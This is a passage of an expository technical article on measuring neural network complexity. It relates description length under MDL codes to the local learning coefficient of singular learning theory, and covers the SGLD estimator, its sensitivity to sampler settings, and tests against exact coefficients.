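# Measured description length of trained neural networks and estimates of their local learning coefficient

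## What are a network's description length and its local learning coefficient?

The description length of a trained neural network is the number of bits needed to transmit the network, or to transmit data with its help, using a code that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. The network's local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ) describes the region around the trained weights where the loss is almost the same. It is the exponent that governs how fast the volume of this region shrinks as the allowed difference in loss approaches zero. Researchers use both quantities to measure a network's complexity. Description length comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, introduced by Jorma Rissanen in 1978, which says that the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed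 from about 2001 for statistical models with redundant parameters.

Intuitively, a network's description length and its local learning coefficient should be related. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, a sender can transmit any one of them, so the weights can be specified less precisely and with fewer bits.

### Probabilities as code lengths

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to every possible message. A sender who wants to send messages without separators between them needs a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. For three messages, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code, but 0, 10 and 01 do not, because 0 is the beginning of 01.

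A prefix code can have only a limited number of short codewords, because the sum of 2^(−length) over all messages must be at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality, and a prefix code exists for any set of lengths that satisfies it. Probabilities sum to 1, so every probability distribution p corresponds to a code that uses −log₂ p bits for each message, and every code corresponds to a distribution. The codewords above have lengths 1, 2 and 2, which match probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Grünwald (2004) calls this correspondence the most important observation in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*. Real codewords have whole numbers of bits, but rounding adds at most one bit to an entire dataset, so researchers ignore it and use fractional lengths.

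A classifier is therefore a code for labels. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the network and the inputs, such as a set of photographs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender needs 0.15 bits to transmit a label to which the network gives probability 0.9, and 3.32 bits if the network gives ten classes equal probability. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that the total number of bits equals the cross-entropy loss that training minimizes, summed over the dataset. A language model is a code for text in the same way, with the next token in place of the label.

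### Two-part codes and redundancy

The receiver does not normally have the trained network, so in a two-part code the sender transmits a model first and then the data encoded with that model. This is the oldest of the codes that Grünwald and Roos (2019) review in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*. Its length is the number of bits used for the model plus the number used for the data. A more detailed model usually takes more bits to describe but reduces the bits needed for the data. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) applied this sum to neural networks, adding the bits that describe the weights to the bits that describe the network's errors on the training data.

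The usual yardstick for such a code is its redundancy, the code length in excess of what a sender who knew the true data distribution would need. Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and 1,000 flips to transmit. If both sides already knew the 90%, the flips would cost 469 bits on average. Otherwise the sender has to state the bias first:

- With 32 bits for the bias, the flips cost no more than they must, and the redundancy is 32 bits.
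- With 4 bits, the sender can pick one of 16 evenly spaced values. The nearest is 0.906, which makes the flips only 0.3 bits dearer, so the redundancy is 4.3 bits.
- With 1 bit, the choice is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the redundancy is over 105 bits.

So the best precision is fairly coarse, and it depends on how much the rounding increases the loss. The best trade-off is hard to find for a large network, so experimenters tend to choose a loss tolerance ε, the largest increase in loss they will allow, and then compress as far as that permits. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) define a network's compressibility this way in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*.

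### Why the number of weights overstates the information

The crudest way to send a network is to write out every weight as a 32-bit number, which takes 32 million bits for one million weights. Sending the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, takes only 166,000 bits without a network, at log₂ 10 bits per label. Blier and Ollivier observe that the two-part code is then about 200 times longer than the labels it was supposed to compress. If all those bits were needed, the network would contain far more information than the labels it learned from.

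Most of those bits hold no information about the data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2025) measured the most that GPT-style models could memorize across datasets of different sizes, and found a limit of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter, as cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). These figures are capacities, so a network that has found a simple rule may use much less. Any figure that depends only on the parameter count is also the same for every network of a given architecture, whether it has learned a rule or memorized a list.

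Part of the excess is needless precision, as with the coin. The rest comes from the way networks use their weights. Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and every small change to the weights alters the predictions to first order. (Formally, the second condition is that the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere.) A model that fails either condition is singular, and its loss has flat directions or sharper degeneracies at its minima. Neural networks fail the first condition. In many of them, for example, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving the weights leading out leaves the outputs unchanged. Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, argue that the right count of effective parameters in a singular model is Watanabe's learning coefficient. The LLC is the version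 of this coefficient for a single minimum.

### The volume law

Take a minimum w* of the loss and a small ball around it in which no weights do better. The loss here is the population loss, an average over the true data distribution and not over a training sample. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted a theorem of Watanabe's to this setting. As ε goes to zero,

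V(ε) ~ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0, a positive rational number λ and a positive integer m. The exponent λ is the LLC. The integer m is the multiplicity, and when it equals 1, as it often does in simple examples, the logarithm drops out.

Volumes can be converted to bits because probabilities correspond to code lengths. If a sender treats all weights in the ball as equally likely, specifying the low-loss region takes log₂(B/V(ε)) bits, where B is the ball's volume. When m = 1, halving a small ε multiplies V(ε) by 2^(−λ), which adds λ bits.

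Four simple loss functions show where the exponent comes from. Each has its minimum at the origin. Each weight ranges from −1 to 1, because a square is easier to work with than a ball and gives the same exponent.

For the loss w1² + w2², the weights with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so the local learning coefficient λ is 1.

For w1² with w2 free, the region is a strip. The first weight must lie within √ε of zero, and the second can take any value in its range of length 2, so the area is 2√ε times 2, or 4√ε, and λ = 1/2. Halving ε leaves 71% of the area.

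The slanted valley, (w1 − √2·w2)², has zero loss all along the line w1 = √2·w2. For any fixed w1, the second weight can move over an interval of length √2·√ε. Across the full range of w1 the area is 2√2·√ε, or about 2.83√ε, so λ is again 1/2. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth and invertible change of coordinates does not change the LLC, and the slanted valley is the previous strip in other coordinates. The constant did change, from 4 to 2.83. Changing either weight alone now raises the loss, although the loss depends on only one combination of the two. This matters for any method that rounds weights one at a time.

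For the loss w⁴ on a single weight, the region is the interval within ε^(1/4) of zero. Its length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, and halving ε shrinks the interval to 84% of its length. The loss has one isolated minimum and no flat direction, but the minimum is degenerate because the second derivative is zero there.

| Loss | V(ε) | λ | Bits at ε = 0.01 | Bits at ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | πε | 1 | 6.99 | 7.99 |
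| w1², w2 free | 4√ε | 1/2 | 3.32 | 3.82 |
| (w1 − √2·w2)² | 2.83√ε | 1/2 | 3.82 | 4.32 |
| w⁴ (one weight) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1.66 | 1.91 |

All four have multiplicity 1. The multiplicity is larger when two valleys cross, as in w1²·w2², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The area is then 4√ε + 2√ε·ln(1/ε). The exponent is still 1/2, but the logarithm makes m = 2, and the region around the crossing shrinks a little more slowly than the region around a single valley.

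In a regular model with d weights, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 at every minimum. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (2026) rederives this value. The LLC of a regular model therefore gives no information beyond the number of weights. In singular models, λ can be much smaller than d/2, can differ between minima of the same network, and depends on the data as well as the architecture.

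### Curvature and flat minima

The link between flat minima and short descriptions predates the LLC. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and again in a longer 1997 article, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber looked for large connected regions of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They used MDL to argue that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe than a sharp one because its weights can be stated less precisely, and they took this to favour simple networks that overfit less. Their algorithm relied on second derivatives of the error, which measure its curvature.

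In a regular model, curvature affects only the constant c. If the loss is 100·w1² + 100·w2², the disc has area πε/100, a hundredth of what it was before, which makes the description 6.6 bits longer at every tolerance. Halving ε still adds one bit, as it did for the shallow bowl, so λ = 1 in both cases. In a singular model, curvature can fail to describe the low-loss region at all. The second derivatives of w⁴ and w1²·w2² are all zero at the origin, so a quadratic approximation would put no limit on either region, though both shrink at definite rates as ε decreases.

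We can't assume that c is negligible. The round bowl w1² + w2² has an LLC of 1, while the very narrow valley 10,000·w1², with w2 free, has an LLC of 1/2. At ε = 0.01, the valley's low-loss region has an area of 0.004 and the bowl's has an area of 0.031, even though the valley has the lower LLC. The valley's region is larger only when ε is below about 0.00016. The LLC describes the limit as ε approaches 0, but compression experiments run at a particular tolerance, which may be far from that limit.

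### Three kinds of measured code

Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a large network, so researchers report its length under a specific code. An online (prequential) code sends the labels, or the text, in blocks, encoding each block with a model trained on the blocks already sent. It never sends the weights because the receiver can repeat the training. A variational (bits-back) code sends both weights and labels. The sender draws the weights from a distribution, and the random bits used in the draw are subtracted from the total length because the receiver can recover them. A third family of methods rounds, factorizes or prunes the weights to shorten their description until the loss increase reaches the tolerance. Studies of this kind usually count only the weights and leave out the data. Description lengths from different families are therefore not directly comparable.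 Researchers estimate the LLC separately, by sampling, and the estimated LLC (λ̂) can differ greatly from the true value (λ).

Urdshals and colleagues connect the two quantities in theory by proving that a two-part code exists whose redundancy grows, to leading order, as λ log n, where n is the number of data points. The proof shows only that an idealized code exists, so it leaves open what happens when a practical compression method is applied to a real network.

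The most important case is that of networks with equal loss. A network can reach a given loss by memorizing its training data or by finding a general rule, and Urdshals and colleagues suggest that memorizing uses a larger share of the weights. If so, a complexity measure could tell the two apart and might help to predict how each network will behave on unfamiliar data. *Patterning* (2026) similarly treats the LLC as the quantity that determines which of several equally accurate algorithms Bayesian learning favours. The comparison requires equal fit, since one network might otherwise need a longer description simply because it had learned more. The question is whether, of two solutions that fit equally well, the one with the lower LLC compresses further.

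## Why should a lower coefficient mean a shorter code?

The main argument is a theorem about two-part codes that Urdshals and colleagues published in October 2025. Suppose the sender and receiver share a network architecture and a bounded range W of allowed weights. The data are n independent draws from a distribution q, and some setting of the weights reproduces q exactly. Then there is a two-part code with redundancy

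R = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

Here λ is the learning coefficient of q for this model, m is its multiplicity, and O(1) is a remainder that does not grow with n. The logarithms are natural, so R is in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). When m = 1, doubling the data adds about λ bits to the redundancy. A distribution with a lower λ therefore has a shorter code once n is large enough for the first term to outweigh the remainder.

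### How the proof works

The weights vary continuously, but a code has only countably many codewords. The sender and receiver therefore agree on a finite list of distributions, spaced so that every distribution the model can express is within ε of one on the list. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra nats per data point from encoding with the wrong distribution. The list contains distributions rather than weights, so two settings of the weights that give the same predictions count once.

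Each distribution on the list gets a codeword of length log(Vol(W)/V(ε)), which converts volume into code length as in the previous section. Vol(W) is the volume of the whole weight range, and V(ε) is now the volume of the weights whose predictions lie within ε of that distribution. These lengths are approximate because the neighbourhoods overlap. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say that a careful choice of centres keeps the discrepancy small.

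λ enters at this step. If every listed distribution had a codeword of the same length, codeword length would not depend on how much of the weight range each distribution occupied.

To send a dataset, the sender finds the distribution that fits it best, looks up the nearest one on the list, transmits its codeword and encodes the data using that listed distribution. A smaller ε makes the list finer, so it contains a better match for the data, but V(ε) is also smaller and the codeword longer. The proof sets ε = a/n for some constant a.

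A list much finer than 1/n is wasteful because sampling noise already puts the best-fitting distribution about 1/n away from q. In 1,000 flips of the 90% coin from the previous section, the share of heads typically misses 90% by about one percentage point, so sending that share to five decimal places would mostly describe noise. A much coarser list also makes the total code longer. If ε = g/n and g grows with n, the data take up to g extra nats to encode, while the codeword gets shorter by only about λ log g.

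A simplified calculation shows the balance for λ = 100 and n = 1,000,000. It assumes that V(ε)/Vol(W) is exactly ε^λ and that the listed distribution raises the loss by exactly ε.

| ε | Codeword (bits) | Extra bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/n | 2,325 | 0.1 | 2,325 |
| 1/n | 1,993 | 1.4 | 1,995 |
| 10/n | 1,661 | 14 | 1,675 |
| 100/n | 1,329 | 144 | 1,473 |
| 1,000/n | 997 | 1,443 | 2,439 |
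| 10,000/n | 664 | 14,427 | 15,091 |

The best value of a in this calculation is λ. The theorem doesn't fix a, because the effect of a doesn't grow with n, but here choosing a = 1 rather than a = 100 changes the code length by over 500 bits.

The last step turns volumes into λ. The volume law describes the weights around q, whereas the codeword depends on the volume around the listed distribution, which moves as the data change. Urdshals and colleagues prove that when the listed distribution is within ε of q, each volume fits inside the other after ε is multiplied by a constant. Multiplying ε by a constant multiplies ε^λ by another constant, and that adds only a fixed amount to the logarithm. So

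−log V(ε) = λ log(1/ε) − (m − 1) log log(1/ε) + O(1),

and putting ε = a/n gives the theorem. The multiplicity has a minus sign because a larger m means a larger volume and a shorter codeword.

The toy losses from the previous section can serve as a check. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the right scale for a million data points, specifying the low-loss region takes 20.3 bits for the bowl w1² + w2² and 10.5 bits for the slanted valley. The valley needs about half as many bits, as expected from the coefficients, which are 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the valley.

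### The comparison with regular models

A regular model allows a simpler code, which rounds every weight to a grid with spacing of about 1/√n. Near a regular minimum, the loss rises with the square of the displacement, so shifting a weight by 1/√n raises the loss by about 1/n. Each weight then takes about ½ log n to encode, and d weights take (d/2) log n. For the one-parameter coin model, Grünwald and Roos give a model complexity within a constant of ½ log n. With 1,000 flips, ½ log₂ n is 5.0 bits, close to the 4.3 bits of redundancy for the 4-bit code in the earlier example.

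For a network with a million weights and a million data points, the two formulas are far apart:

- If the model were regular, the leading term would be 500,000 × log₂ 1,000,000, or about 10 million bits.
- If it is singular with λ = 100, the leading term is 100 × log₂ 1,000,000, or about 2,000 bits.

The value 100 is only an illustration. Urdshals and colleagues estimated coefficients in the hundreds for language models with millions to billions of weights, but they consider these values unrealistic and list them among the problems with current practice.

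The 2,000-bit figure omits terms that are constant in n, so it isn't the length of an actual message. Those terms can still be proportional to the number of weights. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) quotes a classical bound for regular models that includes the constants. Its main term is (d/2) log(n/2π), and dividing n by 2π removes 1.3 million of the 10 million bits. Two more terms depend on the prior density at the true weights and on the curvature there. The two-part code theorem gives no value for the corresponding terms in a singular network, and with a million weights they could easily exceed 2,000 bits.

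### When a higher coefficient gives the shorter code

In a singular model, different minima can have different losses and different coefficients. To leading order, the total code length for n data points sent with weights near a particular minimum is

n·L + λ log n,

where L is the loss at that minimum and λ its LLC. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give the fuller version of this formula, with the multiplicity and a bounded remainder, for the Bayesian free energy of a region around one minimum.

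Suppose minimum A has a loss of 0.50 nats per data point and λ = 20, while minimum B has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 100. Describing B takes an extra 80 log n nats, but the code for each data point is 0.01 nats shorter. The two totals are equal when 0.01·n = 80 log n, at about n = 91,400.

| n | Total for A (bits) | Total for B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,479 | 8,398 |
| 91,400 | 66,261 | 66,261 |
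| 1,000,000 | 721,746 | 708,914 |

A is simpler, so its code is shorter on small datasets. Beyond 91,400 points, B's better fit outweighs its longer description. If B had the same loss as A, its code would always be longer. At a million data points, the difference would be 80 × 19.9, or about 1,600 bits. This is the formal reason to expect that, of two solutions that fit equally well, the one with the lower coefficient compresses further.

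Even then, the remainder can reverse the order for moderate n. The very narrow valley from the previous section has a lower LLC than the round bowl, but with ε = 1/n it gets a shorter code only beyond about 6,200 data points. The theorem does not determine where this crossover falls for a real network.

The switch between A and B applies to both code lengths and Bayesian learning, in which a probability distribution over the weights sharpens as data arrive. Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the slope of the loss from one starting point. In an experiment that Urdshals and colleagues cite, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a toy network both ways, and in both cases the loss fell while the LLC rose. Well-developed theory explains the Bayesian result, but the SGD result is so far only an observation. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry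 of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also treats the link to SGD as a conjecture. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) presents mathematicians with the open question of which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data.

### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

The theorem requires independent data points, but the words in a text depend on one another. Urdshals and colleagues call this "a severe theoretical weakness" for applications to language. They work around it by treating each chunk of text that fills the model's context window as a single data point, which is reasonable for pretraining because the chunks arrive in random order. They add that the framework doesn't yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also covers a base model's ability to compress internet text but not its other capabilities.

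The workaround makes two other assumptions harder to accept. One is that the set of possible outcomes is finite. Urdshals and colleagues assumed this to simplify the exposition and see no fundamental obstacle to lifting the restriction. The other is that every distribution in the model gives every outcome a probability of at least some δ > 0. A transformer with bounded weights meets both conditions, since its final layer never outputs a probability of exactly zero. But δ can't exceed 1 divided by the number of outcomes, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with a context of 2,048 gives about 10^9,623 outcomes.

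The size of δ matters because the step that compares volumes uses a constant C of order 1/δ, which allows the codeword to be longer by up to λ log C. With λ = 100 again, the allowance is at least about 1,600 bits if the outcomes are single tokens, nearly as large as the leading term of 2,000 bits. If they are whole contexts, it is at least 3.2 million bits. These are the amounts the proof allows, and the true remainder may be far smaller. But the proof alone doesn't guarantee that λ log n dominates the redundancy of a language model at any realistic n.

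The theorem also assumes that the model is realizable, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces q exactly. No one expects a transformer to do that for internet text. Watanabe's theory offers a weaker condition, which Troiani and Murfet use for a related result. It requires that all the best weights make the same predictions and that, for any other weights, the mean squared difference in log-probability from the best ones is at most a constant times the excess loss. The result then measures code length against the best weights the model has, and λ plays the same role as before. Dropping realizability therefore seems to do less damage than dropping any of the other assumptions.

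The remaining issue is the limit of infinite data. *From SLT to AIT*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire AI, derives a bound for Bayesian learning that holds for any n and any ε and doesn't need independent data. The learner's total prediction error is at most the error of any chosen network, plus a tolerance term of order nε, plus the logarithm of the ratio of the prior volume to the volume of weights that match this network to within ε. This bound resembles the two-part code, but the matching weights must agree with the chosen network on every possible input, whereas the LLC only requires agreement on average over the data. The stricter requirement makes the volume smaller and the bound looser. The essay leaves open whether that volume follows a power law with an exponent like λ. So a large volume of equivalent weights still means a short description at finite n, but the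 formula λ log n may not hold.

### A code that nobody can build

Urdshals and colleagues assume that the sender and receiver can construct the same list of distributions and know the volume V(ε) around each entry. Neither is feasible for a real network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that two-part codes are also usually not the shortest codes of their kind.

Troiani and Murfet make the construction more explicit. The list in the original proof depends on n, so the code changes whenever the dataset grows. They replace it with one fixed program that generates data at random and doesn't depend on n or the dataset. The program starts with the whole weight range as a single cell. Before producing the t-th data point, it moves to successively smaller cells inside the current one, choosing each with probability proportional to its share of the prior. It stops when the log-probability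 of every outcome varies by at most 1/t² within the cell. Then it draws a data point using the weights at the cell's centre.

The errors 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … add up to no more than π²/6 nats, or about 2.4 bits, however long the program runs. Up to that error, the probability that the program produces a given dataset equals the Bayesian evidence, which is the average probability of the dataset over all weights. The corresponding code length therefore has the same λ log n term. The program is explicit but just as impractical, because encoding an actual dataset with it would require summing over the cells, and halving the range of each of a million weights just once gives 2^1,000,000 cells.

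In both results, a low coefficient guarantees a short code, up to the remainder, but a high coefficient doesn't rule one out. For example, a regular model with a million weights has a learning coefficient of 500,000, so the volume-based code needs about 10 million bits at n = 1,000,000. But if the true value of every weight is 1/2, the instruction "set every weight to 1/2" describes the weights completely. Troiani and Murfet obtain only an upper bound for the same reason. They compare λ with the Solomonoff distribution, which adds up the contributions of all programs that could have produced the data, and some of those programs may be much shorter than any volume-based code. Practical compression methods can also exploit regularities in the weights that volume doesn't reflect.

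### From the true distribution to a checkpoint

The theorem's coefficient λ is defined for q and depends on the whole weight range W. If several regions of W reproduce q, the one with the smallest exponent contains nearly all of the volume once ε is small, so it determines λ. Training ends in one region, where the local coefficient can be larger than λ. The theorem's code would still be short, because it transmits the distribution and the receiver can use any weights that produce it.

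Compression experiments, by contrast, start from the weights that training found and compress those. For these experiments, Urdshals and colleagues offer what they call a less formal argument, which uses the volume law around a single minimum to estimate how coarsely each weight can be rounded. This argument, rather than the theorem, links the LLC of a trained network to its compressibility.

The theorem also requires the weights to be at a minimum of the loss. A checkpoint saved partway through training is not at one, because nearby weights have lower loss. Chen and Murfet give a possible reason why sampling procedures still return stable values at such checkpoints. They decompose the data distribution into patterns of different strength and prove, under certain assumptions, that estimates of the LLC hardly respond to the weakest ones. A network that has learned only the strong patterns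 may then be close to a minimum of the loss on a simplified version of the data, and the estimate would describe that loss. The λ in the theorem is the coefficient for the full distribution, which can differ from this estimate.

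## How is the coefficient estimated, and what does the estimate capture?

Exact values of the LLC are known for only a few kinds of model, because deriving them requires difficult algebraic geometry. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds for networks with a single hidden layer, covering many smooth activation functions. Nobody has an exact value for a transformer trained on text, so researchers estimate the LLC. The standard method, from Lau and colleagues, randomly perturbs the trained weights in a controlled way and measures how much the loss rises on average.

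### Average loss in place of volume

Imagine drawing weights near w* at random, with probability proportional to exp(−nβ·K), where K is the loss of the drawn weights minus the loss at w*. The factor nβ is the inverse temperature, and a larger value favours low-loss weights more strongly. (Here n is the number of data points and β a separate factor, but only their product matters for the draw.)

When the multiplicity is 1, the volume law implies that the amount of volume at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting this by exp(−nβ·ε) gives a gamma distribution, whose mean is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore recovers λ, which gives the estimator:

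λ̂ = nβ·(average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the trained weights).

For the loss w⁴ with nβ = 100, the average excess loss is 0.0025. Multiplying it by nβ gives 1/4, the correct coefficient. For more complicated losses, this product matches the coefficient only in the limit of large nβ, because the samples then stay where the volume law holds.

Lau and colleagues derive the same formula from the Bayesian free energy and set β to 1/log n, following a theorem of Watanabe's. The theorem also allows any fixed multiple of 1/log n, as Chen and Murfet note, so the experimenter has some freedom in choosing the temperature.

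To make the method practical, the estimator approximates the population loss with the loss on the available data. It also replaces the ball's sharp boundary with a factor that favors weights near w*. This factor multiplies each probability by exp(−(γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²), where γ is the localization strength. Without it, the samples could move to a different minimum.

### The sampler

Drawing exactly from this distribution is impossible for a large network, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. With step size η, it works as follows:

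1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient on a small random batch of data, and record the loss.
3. Move the weights by η/2 times the sum of −nβ·(gradient) and γ·(w* − w).
4. Add Gaussian noise with variance η to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the length of the chain.
6. Discard the early part of the chain, average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

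The noise pushes the weights outwards, while the gradient and the pull bring them back. If the chain is too short or the steps are too small, the weights don't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. Large steps make the estimate too high. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) calculates this error for the loss u², whose coefficient is 1/2. A moderate step size gives 0.526 even with an infinitely long chain, and doubling the step size gives 0.556. With much larger steps, the chain can diverge and give no estimate.

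Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the chain until the recorded loss is flat, since even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. They also advise a small γ, between 1 and 10, because a strong pull can outweigh the loss.

Urdshals and colleagues chose quite different settings for Pythia, a family of open language models with public training checkpoints. They used nβ = 30, γ = 300 and four chains of 100 or 200 steps, with a step size that depends on the model. Their sampler is also preconditioned, which means it rescales each weight's steps according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. Computing time helps explain the short chains, since one estimate for the model with 6.9 billion weights took about 3.5 hours on an H200 processor.

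### What the estimate returns for a quadratic loss

A simplified calculation, which is not a result from Urdshals and colleagues, shows how much these settings matter. Suppose the loss near w* is quadratic, so that the excess loss is ½·Σ h_i·x_i². Here x_i is the displacement along one of the principal directions of curvature, and h_i is the curvature in that direction, an eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). Under exact sampling, each x_i follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/(nβ·h_i + γ). Averaging the excess loss and multiplying by nβ gives

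λ̂ = ½ Σ nβ·h_i / (nβ·h_i + γ).

With γ = 0, every curved direction adds 1/2 to the estimate, however sharply it curves, and every flat direction adds nothing. The total is the correct LLC for a quadratic loss. With a positive γ, a direction's contribution grows with its curvature h_i. It is close to 1/2 when h_i is far above γ/(nβ), 1/4 when the two are equal, and close to 0 when h_i is far below.

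For the Pythia settings, γ/(nβ) is 300/30, or 10. An eigenvalue of 1,000 adds 0.495 to the estimate, an eigenvalue of 10 adds 0.25, and an eigenvalue of 1 adds 0.045. When all the eigenvalues are far below 10, the formula reduces to 0.05 times their sum, which is the trace of the Hessian. The estimate then measures average curvature, not the number of directions. Small random errors in the weights also raise a quadratic loss in proportion to the trace, so such an estimate could correlate with compressibility because of curvature alone.

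The toy losses from earlier sections show how much the results can change. The last column uses γ = 1 and nβ = 4,621, which is n/log n for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

| Loss | True λ | λ̂ at nβ = 30, γ = 300 | λ̂ at nβ = 4,621, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 0.167 | 1.000 |
| (w1 − √2·w2)² | 1/2 | 0.188 | 0.500 |
| 10,000·w1², w2 free | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| w⁴ (one weight) | 1/4 | 0.001 | 0.249 |

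At the Pythia settings, the round bowl gets the second-lowest estimate although it has the highest coefficient. The slanted valley and the very narrow valley have the same coefficient, but their estimates differ by a factor of 2.7. The estimate for w⁴ is nearly zero because the pull holds the weight so close to zero that the loss has no effect.

The estimate also depends on how a network scales its weights. The loss (w1·w2 − 1)² is zero at both (1, 1) and (2, ½), and the product is the same at both points. The curvatures there are 4 and 8.5, so with the Pythia settings the formula gives estimates of 0.14 and 0.23. Lau and colleagues found stable estimates when they rescaled adjacent layers of a small network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, but they used a preconditioner set by hand to undo each rescaling.

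The real Pythia estimates depart from this formula in at least three ways. One is chain length. With the plain update from the previous subsection, the variance in a nearly flat direction would approach its full value at a rate that depends on η·γ:

| Pythia model | Step size | Steps per chain | Share of full variance at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 10⁻³ | 200 | 100% |
| 31M, 70M | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 100% |
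| 160M, 410M | 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 99.8% |
| 1B, 1.4B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 59% |
| 2.8B | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 26% |
| 6.9B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9% |

Preconditioning changes these percentages, perhaps greatly, because it can make the effective steps much larger. The settings still differ too much to put estimates for models of different sizes on the same scale.

The third departure is that the loss isn't quadratic over the distances involved. By the definition of λ̂, an estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 means that the sampled weights had an average loss 3.3 nats higher than the trained weights. Urdshals and colleagues measure loss per token and report estimates in the hundreds, so their samples include networks that predict text far worse than the trained network does. By comparison, the loss tolerance in their main compression experiments is only 0.5.

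### Tests against known coefficients

The best evidence for the method comes from deep linear networks, which have layers of weights but no nonlinear activation. Such a network computes only a product of matrices, but its loss has complicated singularities. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for its learning coefficient in 2024. Lau and colleagues generated about 545 random networks of this kind, with between a thousand and 100 million weights. Their estimates closely matched the formula's values across that range, whether they started from the true weights or from weights found by SGD.

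The sampler had much more favourable conditions in these tests than on the Pythia models. The tests set γ to 1, ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps, kept only the last tenth of each chain and tuned the step size separately for each range of model sizes. The formula also gives the lowest local learning coefficient among all the global minima, whereas each test used a randomly chosen minimum, whose coefficient could be higher.

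Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed that ambiguity by constructing weights whose individual LLC they could compute, some at a network's most degenerate minima and others at more typical ones. They compared five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million weights. Each sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes where the method's average error was near zero. Preconditioned SGLD of the kind used on Pythia worked over a wider range of step sizes. Its failures are also easier to notice when the steps are too large, which helps when the true LLC is unknown.

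The errors depended on the kind of minimum. Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate minima and was accurate at typical ones, while the preconditioned sampler overestimated it at typical ones. Such errors could distort a comparison between two networks even if the experimenter keeps the settings fixed.

No theorem guarantees that the samplers converge here. Existing proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this condition. They regard why local sampling works as an open theoretical problem.

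A harder test comes from Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*. Their algorithm computes the exact coefficient for models with two parameters whose loss behaves like a polynomial near the minimum. They applied it to small networks that use powers as activation functions and repeat the same weights in every layer, and then ran SGLD on the same networks. With squaring as the activation, the results were:

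| Layers | Exact λ | λ̂ from SGLD | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings throughout (γ = 1, a step size of 10⁻⁵ and five chains of 10,000 steps), so better tuning might shrink the errors. Short chains are a plausible cause, because noise alone moves a weight only about 0.3 in 10,000 steps of this size, while the distance over which the loss stays almost flat grows with the network's depth.

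The experiment also tests whether estimates at fixed settings at least rank the networks correctly. With cubes and fourth powers included, it covers ten networks with different exact coefficients, and the estimates rank 42 of the 45 pairs correctly. All three errors occur between networks with neighbouring coefficients. For example, the two-layer network with cubes has a λ of 0.188 and an estimate of 0.081, while the one with fourth powers has a λ of 0.150 and an estimate of 0.093.

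### Checkpoints that are not minima

At a checkpoint from the middle of training, the loss usually still slopes in some direction, so the samples drift towards lower loss until the pull towards w* stops them.

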